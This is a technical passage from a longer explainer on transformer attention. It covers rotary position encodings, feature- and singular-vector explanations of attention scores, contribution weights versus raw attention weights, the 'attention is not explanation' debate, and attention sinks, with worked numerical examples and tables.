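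Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found both uses in Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024. They measured the lengths of the arrows at each speed, which limit how much a pair can contribute to the score. In every layer, the slow pairs were the longest on average. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using fast pairs. Both attend by position alone, head 5 to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. A head without any position information could not produce these patterns, because a repeated token would have the same key everywhere and receive the same score.

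Barbero and colleagues dispute the common explanation that rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance. For queries and keys with random entries, the expected score is zero at every distance. For any chosen distance, there is also some query and key whose score is highest at that distance.

Even slow pairs can misalign two tokens that match in content if the tokens are far enough apart. Over the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3 can read, a pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token would complete about two turns. Llama 3's designers slowed the slowest rotation to about 1/500,000 of a radian per token. Barbero and colleagues instead trained models of 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on one dataset and from 6.4429 to 6.4422 on another. This suggests that models can do without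 the slowest rotations, though the second improvement is too small to mean much, and the texts were at most about 8,000 tokens long.

The six-term split of GPT-2's scores does not carry over to rotary models. The score is still linear in the stream at each position, but the matrix between the two streams changes with distance, so there is no separate positional term. Researchers can instead test how a head behaves, using scores that Urrutia (2025) introduced in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. As *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) explains them, a head is positional if its weights stay at the same positions when the tokens are shuffled, and symbolic if the weights move with the tokens. In the rotary language models that Urrutia examined, a head's behaviour corresponded closely to the rotation speeds it used. On artificial tasks, changing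 which speeds the heads could use also changed the model's performance.

### Pointing and averaging

When one score exceeds the rest by several points, the head puts most of its weight on a single token, and its context vector is nearly a copy of that token's value vector. When the scores are close together, the context vector is close to an average of the tokens' value vectors. The quantity 1 / Σ_j α_ij² distinguishes these cases. It equals 1 if one token has all the weight and 50 if fifty tokens share it equally. For weights of 0.88 and 0.12, it is 1.27.

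Six of the twelve heads in GPT-2 small's first layer mostly average over recent tokens. Their positional kernels decline slowly over roughly the previous 50 tokens, and which tokens they weight more heavily depends little on the current one. Their combined output resembles a weighted count of nearby words, with little information about word order. This count is enough for the MLP that follows to detect, for example, that a passage is in Spanish or about religion.

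First-layer heads that spread their weight over many tokens fit the phrase "context vector" most literally, because their output is a blend of the surrounding words. A head that gives 0.98 of its weight to the previous token also produces a context vector by the formula, but its output comes almost entirely from that one token.

Averaging heads are also easier to analyse. *positional kernels of attention heads* argues that when the kernel is wide and content has little influence, the softmax denominator should stay stable across texts, because unusual tokens largely average out. A researcher can then estimate what a token contributes without knowing the rest of the text. In a head that points, a single strong match can make the denominator many times larger and shrink every other token's share.

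### Competition between positions

Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. In "I'm", the head attends from "m" to the apostrophe and from "I" to the start marker.

The head needs no separate mechanism for the "otherwise" case. Suppose the start marker always scores 4, an apostrophe in the right place scores 8, and ten other tokens each score 0.

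| | Weight on apostrophe | Weight on start marker | Weight on the ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe present | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| No apostrophe | – | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The start marker's weight falls from 0.85 to 0.02 between the two texts, although its score is 4 in both. Examining only the current token and the start marker would therefore not explain the change. Head 10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small follows a similar rule. It attends to a nearby copy of the current token if there is one and otherwise spreads its weight fairly evenly.

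Elhage and colleagues mostly read W_QK one pair of tokens at a time in their analysis of small models, but they acknowledge in an aside that an attention weight depends on every visible token. They also point out that scores are not comparable between queries. A score of 4 can give a token most of the attention for one query and very little for another. The largest entries in W_QK therefore show which pairs could have high attention weights, but the actual weights depend on the other tokens in the text.

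### Explaining a score with features

In later layers, the stream no longer splits neatly into a token and a position. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues said their "biggest remaining question" was why models attend where they do. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) offered a partial answer, QK attribution, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

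The method uses sparse autoencoders to approximate the stream at each position as a sum of features. Suppose that feature a has direction u_a and strength f_a at the current position, and feature b has direction u_b and strength g_b at the other position. The score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (u_a W_QK u_bᵀ) / √d + terms for bias and error

If 40 features are active at each position, the sum contains 1,600 feature pairs, which a researcher can sort by size. The total is exact because it includes error terms for whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct, but those terms have no readable description.

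In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, answers "Yes" when a prompt asks for a yes or no on whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt says "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads that attend from the color word back to "banana". Concordance heads attend to it when the color fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the color does not fit. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out a banana's color and then compares it with the stated one.

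QK attribution traced the difference to specific pairs of features. The yellow and banana pair raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and the red and banana pair did the reverse. The researchers tested this on the yellow prompt by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they don't only handle colors.

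This mechanism fits the textbook description poorly. Different heads attended to "banana" in the two prompts. The features they read there were partly generic noun features, and these did not differ between the prompts in a way that explained the answers. The QK circuit did part of the reasoning by checking whether two things belong together, whereas in the textbook description it only chooses which words to blend.

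QK attribution explains a head's attention scores, but the weight a token receives also depends on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they have to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend somewhere else. They also leave out the effect of token position, so it remains unclear how a head would prefer the most recent of several matching names. The case studies show that the method can find a mechanism, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

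### Singular vectors

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train. The singular value decomposition finds candidate directions from a head's weights alone, by writing the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W_QK = λ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + λ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + λ_64 u_64 v_64ᵀ

Each part contributes λ_k (x_i · u_k)(x_j · v_k) to the score before scaling. This term is large only if the stream at the current position has a large component along u_k and the stream at the other position has a large component along v_k. In GPT-2 small, the sum has at most 64 parts because of the limit on rank. The u vectors are all at right angles to one another, and so are the v vectors. The model's features need not be at right angles, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that singular vectors correspond to anything the model represents.

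Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, first looked for such a correspondence in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. The model had 20 features in 10 dimensions and one head, which they trained to attend when one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, W_QK had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with those two features. In a larger version with 20 such feature pairs, the singular vectors lined up with all of them. The researchers also proved that the alignment is exact under certain conditions, such as when features are spread evenly in all directions.

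Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features. If they do, and only a few features matter for a given choice, then a few of the 64 parts should account for that choice. They measured "relative attention", the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others, which partly accounts for competition between tokens. Their prompts came from the task in which the model must choose between two names, and they studied heads that earlier work had linked to that task. In Pythia-160M, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training, one to four parts were typically enough by the end of training. In GPT-2, the number was also small for most heads across 128 prompts.

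The count somewhat understates how many parts contribute, because it is the smallest number of parts whose sum reaches the total, and parts can be negative. For example, contributions of 5, 4, −3 and −2 sum to 4, so the first part alone is enough, although all four are sizeable. A separate measure that ignores sign also showed the contributions becoming concentrated in fewer parts during training. The concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values cannot explain it.

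In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the top three singular vectors of each kind to describe all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. An automated procedure wrote a description of the texts that activated each vector, then tested whether the description predicted which other texts would activate it. In head 25 of layer 11, the second query vector responds to words about festivals, and its paired key vector responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. Their descriptions scored 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. In a sample text, "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween", and setting the vector pair's singular value to zero weakened that attention.

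High description scores are weak evidence by themselves because, as Cho, Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the same kind of procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. Many of the singular vectors also scored zero. The experiment with "pumpkin" is better evidence, but it measured attention scores, not the model's predictions. Removing part of W_QK is bound to change some scores, so the result is informative only because the change affected the tokens named in the description.

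The choice of the top three vectors is also questionable. Franco and colleagues found that the largest contributions to relative attention often came from parts with some of the smallest singular values. A part with a small λ_k can still contribute a lot if the streams have large components along its two directions. Describing a head by its largest singular values may therefore miss the parts that determine where it attends in practice.

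In the same study, Cho, Yang and colleagues also examined which words heads tend to favour overall. They inserted 800 words into 150 questions and measured how far each word shifted the model's answers from the average. Words with a larger effect, often rare or specific ones such as famous names, tended to align more strongly with the heads' top key vectors. This agrees with the preference for rare tokens that Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2's first layer.

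Pairs of directions have worked less well for describing whole attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues trained a model to rebuild these patterns as a sum of such pairs, with far fewer pairs active at a time than the head has dimensions, and struggled to match the originals closely. Around a thousand pairs accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and these belonged to induction, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and promotes what followed it. Adding more pairs barely helped. The team suspected that no reasonable number would be enough, though it could not rule out a problem with its training method. Franco and colleagues studied selected heads on one task, so the two results may be compatible. A head could use only a few directions for any one choice and still need a great many to cover all the text it processes.

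## Whether a high attention weight means a token matters

Each of a head's attention weights multiplies a projected value vector, so the weights can't be read as percentages of importance just because they add up to 1. Ranking positions by weight alone is safe only if all these vectors are about equally long and all point roughly the way the output does. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) states these two premises and tests them on recent models.

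Suppose a head gives position 1 a weight of 0.8 and position 2 a weight of 0.2. Their projected value vectors point in the same direction but have lengths of 0.1 and 2. Position 1 adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the length of the output, and position 2 adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The output has a length of 0.48, and position 2 supplies 83% of it despite having the lower attention weight.

"Matters" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a position supplies much of a head's output or that the model would answer differently without that position. Studies of vector length and direction address the position's contribution to the head's output, while most of the dispute over attention as an explanation is about its effect on the model's answer.

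### Vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths in BERT. BERT's input includes a marker at the start and a separator after each paragraph. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads give remarkably large weights to these markers and to commas and full stops, which was puzzling because such tokens carry little meaning. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences, averaging 122 tokens each, through the model and recorded the weight and the projected value vector for every pair of positions in all 144 heads.

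In the average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of the mean. In the most uneven head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Among the tokens that had puzzled people, those with higher weights tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the opening marker, and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. When the researchers multiplied weight by length, they found that the markers and punctuation generally contributed little.

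Attention weight and vector length also differ in how they relate to word frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common in BERT's training data and compared the ranks with each token's average weight and length. The correlation was 0.75 for length and 0.06 for weight, so BERT appeared to play down common words by shortening their vectors rather than by attending to them less. When markers, commas and full stops were left out, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so weight also tends to be somewhat higher for rarer words, though the relationship is much weaker than for length.

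The same correction also helped match words between languages. In a German-to-English transformer, the researchers matched each translated word to a source word, once by the largest weight and once by the longest weighted vector. The vectors gave matches closer to a reference set. Bahdanau and colleagues had supported their reading of attention with pictures of weights, but in a transformer such pictures leave out the lengths of the vectors being weighted.

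Value vectors aren't equally long in GPT-2 either. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) found that many tokens in GPT-2 small and large received very little attention but had long value vectors. They point out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

They also trained a GPT-2 model that rescaled every value vector to the same length, and it trained almost as well as an ordinary one. Uneven lengths therefore seem to arise in ordinary training without being necessary for good performance. Rescaling would not make attention weights a fully reliable measure of how much a token matters, because the vectors could still differ in length after multiplication by the output matrix and could still point in different directions.

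### Contribution weights

A long vector can push against the output or be cancelled by another vector. To account for this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure how far each term extends along the direction of the output. They call the result a contribution weight:

c_ij = α_ij (v_j W_O) · o_i / |o_i|²

The dot is a dot product and the bars stand for length. Since a dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, the formula splits into three factors:

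c_ij = α_ij × (|v_j W_O| / |o_i|) × cos(v_j W_O, o_i)

These are the attention weight, the length of the projected value vector relative to the length of the output vector, and the alignment between those two vectors. Alignment ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

The contribution weights at a position sum to 1. The terms α_ij (v_j W_O) add up to o_i, so their dot products with o_i add up to o_i · o_i = |o_i|². Unlike attention weights, individual contribution weights can be negative or greater than 1, as in this example.

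| Position | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Weighted vector | Length of weighted vector | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.3, 0) | 0.30 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | (4, −1) | (1.2, −0.3) | 1.24 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (1, 3) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | | (1, 0) | | 1 |

Position 1 receives the most attention but contributes negatively to the output. Position 2 contributes more than the whole output because part of its contribution offsets position 1's. Multiplying attention weight by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, correctly ranks position 2 first but gives positions 1 and 3 nearly equal scores. Most of position 3's vector is perpendicular to the output and cancels with part of position 2's vector.

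The same formula works for a whole layer if o_i is the sum of all its heads' outputs. The contribution weights then sum to 1 across all heads and positions combined, so a head with a small output gets a small total. Attention weights don't reflect this because they sum to 1 within each head, regardless of the size of its output.

Both premises fail in Llama-3.1-8B. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that length and alignment varied widely at any given attention weight, especially below 0.2. Alignment averaged about 0.01, whereas reading weights as contributions assumes it is near 1. Across heads and layers, attention weight had a mild negative correlation with relative length (−0.29, on a logarithmic scale) and a weak positive one with alignment (0.15), so a high weight is a poor guide to either factor.

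To see how much accuracy each shortcut loses, they predicted contribution weights from only one or two of the three factors. The table gives the share of variance (R²) each prediction explained in Llama-3.1-8B for all positions after the first.

| Factors used | Educational web text | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.449 | 0.455 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.579 | 0.587 |
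| Attention weight × alignment | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| Relative length × alignment | 0.021 | 0.026 |

Length and alignment predict almost nothing without attention. Attention alone accounts for less than half of the variation, and adding alignment improves the prediction much more than adding length does. Including the first position, which often receives a lot of attention but adds little, lowers the share that attention alone accounts for to 0.055 on the web text.

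The product of all three factors would score exactly 1, because it is the contribution weight by definition. The table therefore shows only how well the shortcuts approximate contribution weights. Testing whether contribution weights identify what the model relies on requires an intervention.

### Removing the vectors that score highest

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran that intervention on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using maths problems and web text of up to 512 tokens. They compared four measures:

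1. the attention weight
2. the attention weight times the length of the projected value vector
3. the same product divided by the length of the layer's output
4. the contribution weight to the layer's output, ignoring its sign

They scored every position in every head by averaging each measure over all the later positions that could attend to it. They then set a chosen fraction of the projected value vectors in each layer to zero and recorded how much the model's perplexity changed. If a measure is good, zeroing the vectors it scores highest should raise perplexity a lot, and zeroing those it scores lowest should change it little.

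Contribution weights did best on both tests for the maths problems, in all four models and at every removal rate. Attention weights did worst. Multiplying them by vector length improved the results, dividing by the output's length helped slightly more, and adding direction helped most. The R² values followed the same order, and direction again made the biggest difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also removed low-scoring vectors during question-answering tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Contribution weights let them remove more vectors before accuracy fell than the other measures did.

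The ranking mostly held on web text, though it changed temporarily in DeepSeek-7B when the researchers removed high-scoring vectors. It was less stable when they chose vectors from the whole model at once instead of layer by layer, but contribution weights still ranked first in most conditions.

The intervention suits contribution weights well because setting a projected value vector to zero removes exactly the term that a contribution weight measures, whereas deleting a word from the text would also change the attention weights. Still, the researchers judged success by the model's predictions, not the layer's output, so the measure could have failed the test.

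A more serious limit is that the main test left out attention sinks, the positions that receive much attention while adding little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone identified sinks as tokens whose vectors point almost exactly the same way as the first token's (a cosine above 0.95), and excluded them from removal because they wanted to compare tokens that carry meaning. When sinks could be removed, removing the vectors with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once. The researchers conclude that attention weights wrongly mark sinks as critical tokens. By the rule of their own test, however, heavy damage after removal counts in a measure's favour. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the measures scored some sinks as unimportant, and performance dropped early when the researchers removed them. The advantage of contribution weights is therefore well supported only for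 ordinary tokens.

### The "attention is not explanation" dispute

Researchers were already arguing about attention weights in 2019, mostly over models that were not transformers. Jain and Wallace studied classifiers built on recurrent networks in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In these, a single attention layer averages the network's vectors, one per word, into a context vector that determines the prediction. Many papers had shown the attention weights as coloured highlights over the words and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

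Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and a different set of weights should produce a different prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared how attention weights rank the words in a text with the rankings from two other measures. One was the gradient, which estimates how much the output would respond to a small change in a word's input. The other was the change in the output after deleting the word. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDB movie reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and deletion. On a task that involved distinguishing posts about hockey from posts about baseball, the values were between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with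 each other much better than either agreed with attention.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suggest that the recurrent network had lowered the agreement because its vector for a word, like the annotations in the 2014 translation model, can hold information about any other word in the text. Transformers have the same difficulty after the first layer, since their vectors can also hold information about other words by then.

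To test whether different weights change the prediction, they kept the recurrent network's vectors and altered only the weights. For one negative review, the classifier put most of its weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. A search found weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the probability by only 0.006. The results were similar for many texts in every dataset, including some in which one word had most of the attention. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving the weight off them changed the prediction.

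Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the evidence about agreement convincing but rejected the experiments with altered weights for two reasons. First, Jain and Wallace had invented new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Second, an average review has 179 tokens, whose vectors the classifier reduces to a single number, so many combinations of weights are bound to give the same result, and finding another one doesn't show that the original explanation is false.

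Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the classifiers needed attention by making all the weights equal and retraining. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for a classifier that separated world news from business news, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for one that detected diabetes. They concluded that altering the weights on the news task can't show whether a high weight means a token matters, because the model barely uses its attention.

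Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention weights changed less than when Jain and Wallace altered them one text at a time. On movie reviews, the imitation matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this supports the original claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

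Last, they tested whether the original weights were better than the imitation's. They used each set of weights to guide a small network that processes every word separately, and measured how well it classified texts.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
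| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitation with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat the small network's own learned weights on all four tasks and the imitation's weights on three, so the original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for classifying reviews in general without being the reason for a particular decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its output. They warn against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation", and their results support it mainly as a source of plausible explanations.

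How easily attention can be manipulated also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of imitation for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention on either task. When the answer is in one place in the text, a model is less able to attend elsewhere.

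Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test that is easier for attention to pass. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of what information those vectors carry about the original words. In classifiers with five or ten categories, they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. When only one did, it was usually the removal of the largest weight.

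They then removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. Going in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order, but going in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually took fewer still. For ten of the 16 models whose vectors included context, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the texts. Ordering by the gradient times the weight often took slightly fewer again. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the removal test and found the same weakness in an ordinary recurrent classifier, but the attention weights in its redesigned classifier ranked the vectors well.

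Serrano and Smith's gradient depends on the length of a position's vector and on how closely that vector points towards the winning category. The product of this gradient and the attention weight combines the same kinds of information as a contribution weight, but measures direction relative to the decision instead of the attention layer's output. On this reading, the 2019 results and the later work on transformers agree that attention weights carry some information about importance and that rankings do better when they also use the vectors.

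### From a head's output to the model's answer

Even an exact measure of how much each position contributes to a head's output can mislead about which positions affect the model's answer. Suppose position A adds (3, 0) to the output and position B adds (0, 0.5). The output is (3, 0.5), and the contribution weights are 0.97 for A and 0.03 for B. If later layers use only the second number, the head's whole effect on the answer comes from B. Contribution weights measure each position's share along the direction of the head's output, but later layers may use a different direction.

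Looking at one head also misses the other ways a word can affect the answer, through other heads and intermediate positions. Removing the word and running the model again captures all of them, but doing this for every word in a long text takes a lot of computation.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested whether attention weights could predict the results of such removals in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report on an American football game and lists a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to those three numbers, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all the heads, a common practice, gives the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

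Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head. To train it, they used 2,000 texts. For each text, they hid a random half of the tokens from all the model's heads, repeated this 32 times, and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. They then fitted the coefficients so that a weighted sum of the heads' attention predicted those changes. For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights, without hiding any tokens.

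On new texts, AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that run the model at least 32 extra times for each text. It also consistently beat the plain average over heads, which did especially badly for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task itself, so largely the same heads seem to be informative across different kinds of text.

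AT2 doesn't use the value vectors. A coefficient can correct for a head whose vectors are usually long or whose output rarely affects the answer, but not for differences between tokens within that head. AT2's success suggests that much of what makes averaged attention unreliable comes from mixing informative heads with uninformative ones. A high coefficient also doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, because the head may attend to the same tokens as the heads that do.

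A good indicator can be enough for practical purposes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two passages mixed with several irrelevant ones. They discarded the lowest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Its answers improved more than when they used average attention to choose which passages to keep.

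## Why so much attention goes to the first token

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight across tokens even when none of them contains useful information. In most large language models, most heads put much of this weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is.

Putting most of its attention on the first token lets a head write almost nothing, if that token's value vector is small. Suppose that vector is (0.05, 0), and that ten later tokens each have a score of 0 and the value vector (1, 0). The table shows what happens as the first token's score rises.

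| First token's score | Weight on first token | Combined weight on the ten others | Length of context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

If the first token scores 8 and one of the ten others scores 12, the token scoring 12 gets 0.98 of the weight and the context vector's length rises to 0.98. The head therefore outputs very little unless another token matches strongly.

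Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that the small value vector is necessary. If one position receives a weight of at least 1 − ε and the head's output has a length of at most δ, that position's value vector can be no longer than

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value vector. For a weight of 0.95, an output of 0.05 and V = 1, the limit is about 0.11. Several vectors can also cancel one another, but once a single position has nearly all the weight, the others are too weak to cancel a long vector there.

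### How researchers found attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted chatbots to run on text of unlimited length. A program generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and it can save memory by keeping only the most recent ones. When they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in Llama-2-13B, perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks.

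The example above shows why deleting the first token can do so much damage. The softmax then multiplies each remaining weight by about 300, so a head that was writing almost nothing now writes a vector of length 1. But the damage varies between models. In Falcon-7B, dropping the first tokens raised perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the sink forms at the first token because the causal mask lets every position attend to it. The model can therefore learn to use it as a sink from any position, whereas positions before a later token can't attend to that token.

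### How common sinks are

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family.

| Model | Threshold | Share of heads above it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.3 | 77.0% |
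| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.3 | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.8 | 78.3% |

Sinks appear even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. In small models that Gu and colleagues trained themselves, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Later training to follow instructions has little effect on sinks.

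Sinks also persist when the text is a random string of tokens. In Llama-3-8B, 91% of heads still exceeded the 0.3 threshold. When the text was one repeated token, the share fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models but only to 62% in GPT-2 XL. The Llama and Mistral models have no position vectors in the residual stream, so every copy of the token starts out identical. An average of identical value vectors is that same vector, so the copies stay identical at every layer and none can become the sink. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each copy, so the first one can remain distinct.

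The first token's contribution is much smaller than its share of attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that it received 0.708 of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 0.142. The paper gives exactly the same numbers for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the first token received 0.632 of the attention and had a contribution weight of 0.243.

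### Massive activations

At the first token, a few entries of the residual stream often grow to hundreds or thousands of times their usual size. Researchers call these entries massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they produce attention sinks in the Llama and Qwen families.

Because the first token can attend only to itself, attention applies the same matrix to it in every text. This pushes almost any token in that position towards one direction. In seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, and the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop them in a similar way, because early heads at those tokens attend mostly to the tokens themselves.

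An early MLP then amplifies whatever lies along that direction, roughly in proportion to the square of its size. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers. Since later layers only add to the residual stream, the resulting huge entries remain until the MLP in layer 31 adds nearly equal values with the opposite sign.

Normalisation turns these entries into a constant signal. The version in Llama divides each vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of entries. Take two first tokens with different streams:

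(1000, 2, −1, 3) → (2.000, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006)

(1000, −3, 2, 1) → (2.000, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002)

After normalisation, the first token's vector is almost the same whichever token it is. Each head therefore computes nearly the same key for the first token in every text, and training can align the head's queries with that key. The value vector is also nearly constant, and the head's weights can make it small. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values were shorter than those of other tokens, even though its stream vector was very large. Its high scores came from the small angle between its key and the other tokens' queries.

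Massive activations are one way to form a sink, but models can form sinks without them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. In the standard design, 46.0% of heads had sinks and the largest activation was 3,818. Normalising each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation to 520 but left sinks in 44.7% of heads. In a third design, replacing normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately cut the largest activation to 153 but raised the share of heads with sinks to 61.0%. Perplexity was between 9.8 and 10.1 in all three designs.

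### An off switch

The simplest account of sinks is that a head attends to the first token in order to do nothing. Many papers on attention call this a "no-op", the engineering term for an instruction with no effect. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to a preceding apostrophe if there is one and to the start marker otherwise. Among the tokens they plotted, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, as this account predicts.

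Gu and colleagues tested the account more directly by giving each head in small models an extra learned key that every position could attend to. Its value vector was fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the head's output. After training, 73% of heads had their sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. Validation loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the standard model. The researchers then replaced the zero vector with fixed vectors of increasing length, so attention to the extra key did add to the output. At the greatest length, in one of the two directions they tried, only 1.5% of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 26% used the first token.

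They also removed the requirement that attention weights sum to 1, by passing each score separately through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with sinks fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, while loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10. Small sigmoid models whose attention weights were rescaled to sum to 1 did develop sinks, so the fixed sum matters more than the softmax's exponential function.

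The requirement that attention weights sum to one may not be the whole explanation. *Falcon-Mamba-7B* belongs to a family of models without softmax attention, but we can still derive from its computation a table of how strongly each token draws on the others. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token comes to dominate this table in the final layers.

### A brake on mixing

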